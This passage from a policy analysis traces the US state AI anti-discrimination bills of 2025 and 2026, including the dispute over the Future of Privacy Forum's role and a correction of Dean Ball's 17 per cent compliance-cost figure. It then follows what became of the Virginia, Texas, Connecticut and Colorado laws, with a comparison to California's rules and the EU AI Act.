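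In January, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had challenged the Forum on social media, according to the institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for ‘hiding’ work*. The Forum's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, replied that it was a "neutral facilitator". He published a longer statement on 25 February, twelve days after Ball's essay. He wrote that the Forum "does not work to import European-style regulation into US states" and that it agreed with Vance that the European model would not work in America. He said the Forum had played no role in the Texas bill, which Capriglione had drafted with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group once led by Brooke Rollins, President Trump's agriculture secretary. Polonetsky then announced that the Forum would stop supporting the working group, to protect its reputation for neutrality.

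The Texas denial is a problem for Ball because he had treated the Texas bill as the one that borrowed most from Europe, but it doesn't settle where the text came from. Capriglione sat on the steering committee and could have taken its ideas to the Texas foundation without help from the Forum's staff. The group's closed sessions were for lawmakers and their staff, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* explains that participants could not share details of the discussions outside. Outsiders therefore had no good way to check either account.

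Maroney's account supports the Forum's description of its own role, but it also supports Ball's claim that some of the ideas came from Europe. In Privacy Daily's *Conn. Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI, Privacy Bills*, he said that the Forum had been "purely providing administrative support". He also discussed the conflict between privacy rules that limit data collection and the need to collect data to test for bias. He said that the EU AI Act had language on this and that he would put some form of it in his own bill. An American lawmaker could borrow from the European law directly, without a nonprofit's help.

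Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, took up the accusation on 7 April. The Senate Commerce Committee (2025), which he chaired, asked the Forum for the names of its lobbyists and of everyone who had worked with the group, a list of its AI meetings since January 2024, and documents about two federal grants. Polonetsky had already said that no grant money paid for the group. In a press release, *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, the committee called the Forum "a key player" in creating the Texas bill, which it described as European in style. Cruz's letter gave no evidence for that role. In a footnote, he traced parts of the Virginia, Texas and Colorado texts to guidance from NIST, a US agency.

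The lawmakers coordinated and said so openly. Ball's evidence doesn't show that the Forum directed them, and he conceded that it was "impossible to say who 'led'" the effort.

### The 17 per cent estimate

Ball estimated the cost of the bills using a figure for the AI Act. He wrote that the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, had found that the Act could raise the cost of any corporate spending on AI by as much as 17 per cent, though 5 to 15 per cent was more typical.

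The figure comes from the CEPS-led study by Renda and colleagues. They estimated the yearly cost of meeting five requirements for a hypothetical AI system that cost €170,000 to develop: training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. The total was €29,277, or 17.22 per cent of the development cost. The largest item was testing and security for robustness and accuracy, at €10,733. After allowing for work that firms would do anyway and for learning over time, they put the total at €18,629, or 11 per cent, by 2025.

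Those percentages apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed would make up just 10 per cent of AI systems. In 2021 another think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, made the same mistake as Ball when it applied the 17 per cent to all AI spending. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) corrected it, adding that even for a high-risk system the full 17 per cent applied only to a firm that did not already meet any of the requirements. According to the clarification, the European Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems to be high-risk. Ball's "5 to 15 per cent" seems to be this share, misread as a cost.

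Suppose a firm spends $1 million on AI, including $100,000 on high-risk systems. At the full rate, compliance costs 17 per cent of the high-risk spending, which is $17,000, or 1.7 per cent of the firm's total AI spending. On Ball's reading, it would cost 17 per cent of the total, or $170,000.

| Share of AI spending that is high-risk | Cost at 17 per cent | Cost at 11 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | $8,500 | $5,500 |
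| 10 per cent | $17,000 | $11,000 |
| 15 per cent | $25,500 | $16,500 |
| 50 per cent | $85,000 | $55,000 |
| 100 per cent | $170,000 | $110,000 |

The bottom row is realistic for a company that makes only hiring software. For most firms, the answer depends on the share in the left-hand column, which nobody knew. Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center for Data Innovation's paper, said so in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, thought the Act's definition was too broad for the 10 per cent assumption to hold. He asked for a new assessment in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022).

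Ball had good reason to expect a higher share. The study predates ChatGPT, and he argued that general-purpose models, with their millions of conceivable uses, could raise the costs. A firm that buys a chatbot for general use may end up using it for hiring or pricing. The study's figures may also be low because they leave out outside lawyers and consultants and use a wage of €32 an hour, which most of the experts at one of the study's workshops thought too low for AI specialists.

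More fundamentally, the figure is hard to apply to Colorado or Virginia because most of the €29,277 pays for work on the system itself, such as testing its robustness, while much of what the states wanted from deployers was assessments, notices, explanations and appeals. The cost of these depends more on the number of uses and people affected than on the price of the software. A firm might pay €240 a year for a chatbot and use it to screen applicants. At the study's wage, one working day on the impact assessment would also cost €240, or 100 per cent of the firm's AI spending. Ball's argument about small deployers would have been stronger if he had estimated the hours instead of using the percentage.

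## What became of the bills, March 2025 to December 2026

Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed House Bill 2094 on 24 March 2025, less than six weeks after Ball's essay on the Brussels Effect. In his veto statement, he argued that the bill's rigid framework would burden small firms and startups most, since they lack large legal departments, and that existing laws already dealt with discrimination and the use of data. Ball had made both arguments, but so had business groups, and Youngkin did not cite him. The bill was one of the least strict of its kind, with a narrow test and low fines.

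### Texas adopts an intent standard

In March 2025 Capriglione replaced House Bill 1709 with House Bill 149, which Governor Greg Abbott signed on 22 June. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Under it, a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent.

If a warehouse employer's hiring software passed more men than women, the disparity alone would not prove under House Bill 149 that the employer intended to discriminate. The attorney general would need more evidence, such as an email showing that the employer chose the software to keep women out. The women could still sue under Title VII, a federal law that a state cannot change.

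Texas dropped the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments, the risk management policies, and most private firms' duties to notify people and explain decisions. The remaining disclosure duties fall mainly on government agencies and health care providers. Texas kept the AI council, but the council cannot make binding rules. The attorney general can still demand a description of a system's purpose, training data, outputs and performance, but only after a complaint. That description would cover much of what an assessment would have recorded. A firm then has 60 days to fix the violation.

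Texas adopted one of the two changes Ball had proposed, defining discrimination by intent, and also removed the assessments. It did not adopt his exemption for generative foundation models, but the intent standard leaves little need for one, because the maker of a general chatbot rarely intends any particular hiring decision, let alone a discriminatory one. The intent standard closely matches Ball's proposal, but there is no known record of Capriglione taking the idea from him. The law's list of purposes, which includes advancing responsible AI and protecting people from foreseeable risks, does not explain why Texas made these changes either.

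### Connecticut fails, then legislates

Connecticut's Senate passed James Maroney's bill in May 2025. The House never voted on it, because Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, had again threatened a veto. Lamont worried, as Polis did in Colorado, that a patchwork of state rules would hold back AI development.

The state enacted a different law in 2026. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that its duties took effect on 1 October and that employers must now disclose in mass layoff notices whether the layoffs involved AI. The law also covers automated decisions, with definitions that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* describes as narrower than those in Colorado's draft rules.

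### Colorado's delay and the xAI lawsuit

Colorado lawmakers tried and failed to amend the 2024 Act in the spring of 2025. That August, Polis put the Act on the agenda of a special session he had called mainly to close a budget gap. Talks broke down over how developers and deployers should share liability, so the legislature only postponed the Act's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It singled out Colorado's law on the ground that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false results. It also required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado in April 2026, and the Justice Department also filed a complaint. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to KPA's *Colorado Workplace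 Compliance News Resources*.

Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the 2024 Act, introduced its replacement four days later with the Senate president, James Coleman. The lawsuit may have hurried them, but they had started preparing before it was filed. According to FPF's comments to the attorney general, the bill included several proposals from a working group that Polis had convened to address complaints about the 2024 Act.

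The bill passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) lists no witness who opposed the bill outright at its first committee hearing. The Colorado Technology Association, which had criticised the 2024 bill, supported this one, as did the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado. The state chamber of commerce, Consumer Reports and several labour groups wanted amendments.

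### What the new law removed and kept

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaces the term "high-risk AI system" with "automated decision-making technology", or ADMT. ADMT is technology that processes personal data to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or other output that someone uses in a decision about a person. The duties apply when the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The law no longer covers legal services and now excludes calculators and databases entirely.

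| Duty in the 2024 Act | What the 2026 law does |
|---|---|
| Take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Removes it |
| Run a risk management programme | Removes it |
| Write an impact assessment every year | Removes it |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days | Removes it |
| Notify people before the decision | Keeps it, but a prominent public notice is enough |
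| Give the principal reasons for an adverse decision | Requires a description of the decision and the ADMT's role, within 30 days |
| Let people correct wrong data | Keeps it, but not for opinions, predictions or scores |
| Offer human review where technically feasible | Requires it where "commercially reasonable" |
| Keep assessments for three years after the last use | Requires compliance records for three years after each decision |
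| Give deployers documentation (developers only) | Keeps a shorter list, without the tests for discrimination |

Colorado no longer requires the paperwork Ball disliked most, but it also no longer exempts small deployers. The letting agency with ten employees must still notify applicants, explain rejections and offer reviews, as it would have under the 2024 Act. It can now train its screening tool on records of its own past tenants without writing an assessment. The dentist in Ball's example, if subject to federal health privacy law as most Colorado practices are, has to give patients little more than a general notice that the practice uses advanced technology. The pricing model that worried Ball would need no assessment.

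The new law also comes close to Ball's exemption for foundation models. A general chatbot is not ADMT if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them. An employer that asks such a chatbot to rank job applicants intends that use, so it would probably lose the exclusion and have to notify the applicants. The chatbot's developer would have no duties if it had never sold the product for that purpose. The law therefore avoids the main flaw in Ball's version, which would let an employer escape its duties by switching to a chatbot.

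Discrimination suits continue under existing state law. The new act settles how developers and deployers share liability, the dispute that had caused the 2025 talks to fail. Courts must divide fault between the two, and a developer is liable only for uses it intended, advertised or contracted for. A contract cannot shift either party's liability for its own acts to the other. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, a firm gets 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

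### A résumé filter under the new law

Suppose an employer in Denver uses a filter to pick ten of 87 job applicants to interview. The recruiter never looks at the other 77, so the filter plainly influences the decision. The numbers come from an example in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the draft that the attorney general published in August.

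The employer must put a notice where people apply. Within 30 days of the decision, it must write to all 77, describing the decision and the filter's part in it and explaining how to find out the filter's name, version and developer and what data it used. An applicant can have incorrect employment dates corrected, but not her score. She can also ask a trained person with the power to reverse the decision to look at her application itself.

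Software can send the letters, but a person has to do the reviews. If 20 of the 77 rejected applicants ask for a review and each takes half an hour, the reviews for one vacancy take ten hours. The 2024 Act also offered appeals, but the cost of its most expensive documents depended on the number of systems. Most of the new cost depends on how many people the employer rejects and how many of them object. An employer can refuse a review that is not commercially reasonable, which limits the cost but also weakens the right to a review.

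A rejected woman will learn that software was involved, which Derek Mobley had to infer, but she can't tell from one letter whether it favoured men. That is the main loss from removing the assessments. The law doesn't require the employer to count how many women the filter passed, though it may do so anyway because it can still face a discrimination suit.

### The attorney general's rules

The legislature told the attorney general, Phil Weiser, to adopt rules by 1 January 2027. The August draft restored a requirement that lawmakers had left out, to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision. A deployer could meet it by naming the applicant's credit score and length of employment, but not by citing "internal standards". A deployer that could not accurately explain how the ADMT had influenced the decision would break the law. An employer that asks a chatbot to rank people could struggle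 to comply, because the chatbot's account of its own ranking may be inaccurate.

Material influence was harder to define, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two tests for it. For example, a hiring manager might see an applicant's score, then interview her and study her work samples. Under the first test, the score counts as a material influence unless its effect was trivial, even if the interview mattered more. Under the second, it may not count if the other evidence played a significantly larger role.

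The department chose the second test for its October draft. That test treats an output as trivial if it is not a "substantial factor". This brings back the 2024 Act's phrase, but the phrase no longer covers every output that could have altered the result.

Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce welcomed that choice but objected to much else in the draft. The draft presumed that a score had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had seen the score and the outcome was consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Crenshaw replied that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool. That is true, but the presumption is rebuttable, and only the employer knows what its reviewer did. An employer that wants to stay outside the law must therefore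 document its human reviews.

Crenshaw also asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The department had promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". He also complained that the department had still published no estimate of what the rules would cost businesses, a burden Ball had begun writing about more than two years earlier.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) made the opposite complaint. In July, EPIC, CFA and Fairplay (2026) asked the department to close "corporate-friendly loopholes" in the act. At the public hearing on 26 October, EPIC's Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. The choice of the second test partly supports her, because applicants may never learn they were scored if the hiring manager's own review clearly outweighs the score. New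 York's law has a similar gap, but in Colorado the attorney general can ask for the evidence.

*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, reports that Weiser adopted the rules on 19 November, though they were not yet final in early December. Staney writes that a manager who interviews every candidate and reads their work can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of that review, but a manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot. An employer must confirm a request for human review within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" with it. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) also reports that the department has adopted the rules, which count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services.

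It is less clear whether the state can enforce the law on 1 January. Staney writes that the order in the xAI case still suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. KPA, a compliance firm, thinks the new law has in practice superseded the case. KPA's view seems more natural, because the court issued its order against the 2024 Act before the replacement existed, and the two laws impose quite different duties. But the new law is in the same part of the state code, and a firm would be rash to rely on either reading.

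### California keeps risk assessments

California, whose rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027, does require assessments. Under the state's privacy regulations, a business must assess the risks before it uses automated decision-making technology for a significant decision such as hiring or lending, and review the assessment at least every three years. Businesses that were already using the technology have until the end of 2027 to complete their first assessment. They must later send a summary to the state's privacy agency, which Colorado's 2024 Act did not require.

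These duties reach fewer firms because, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*, the rules apply only to a business with annual revenue above about $28 million, with personal data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or with more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such data. The technology must also replace human judgement, so the rules on automated decisions do not apply if a reviewer understands the output, weighs it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. The rules would almost certainly not cover the ten-person letting agency or a large employer whose recruiters actually read the applications, but they would cover a large employer whose filter rejects applicants before anyone reads their applications.

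California's assessments are poor evidence for Ball's account of where such duties came from. In November 2020, five months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, voters passed a privacy initiative that ordered the state to write these rules. If there was European influence, it came through privacy law. Colorado's new law has also moved toward privacy law. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* notes that the working group took its terms and requirements from data privacy law. The letter sent after a rejection also has an older American model, the notice that lenders must send under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Colorado lets lenders use a single notice for both laws if it contains everything both require.

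The EU, meanwhile, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, days before those duties were due to start, moved them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products will follow on 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. A Colorado employer will therefore have to tell applicants about its résumé filter eleven months before the AI Act requires a European employer to do so.

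### Ball's later role

Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in April 2025 and left in August. He helped write *America's AI Action Plan*, which the administration published in July. It recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding money for AI, and limit the funding if those rules might make the funding less effective. The plan is the best-documented connection between Ball and policy towards the states, but it did not name Colorado's law. The executive order that named the law came four months after he left.

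He then returned to his newsletter and joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Later in 2025, no longer relying on the states to fix their own bills, he proposed a federal law that would temporarily stop them from regulating AI in several areas, including algorithmic discrimination. The law would also require the largest developers to be open about their safety plans.

The record suggests that people other than Ball brought about the change in Colorado. Polis asked for changes when he signed the Act in May 2024, before Ball had published his essay on impact assessments. One of his objections was that the Act covered more than intentional discrimination. Polis later convened the working group whose proposals went into the 2026 law that replaced it. Ball's essays may have helped persuade some of those involved, but none of the legislature's documents on the 2026 law credits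 him.
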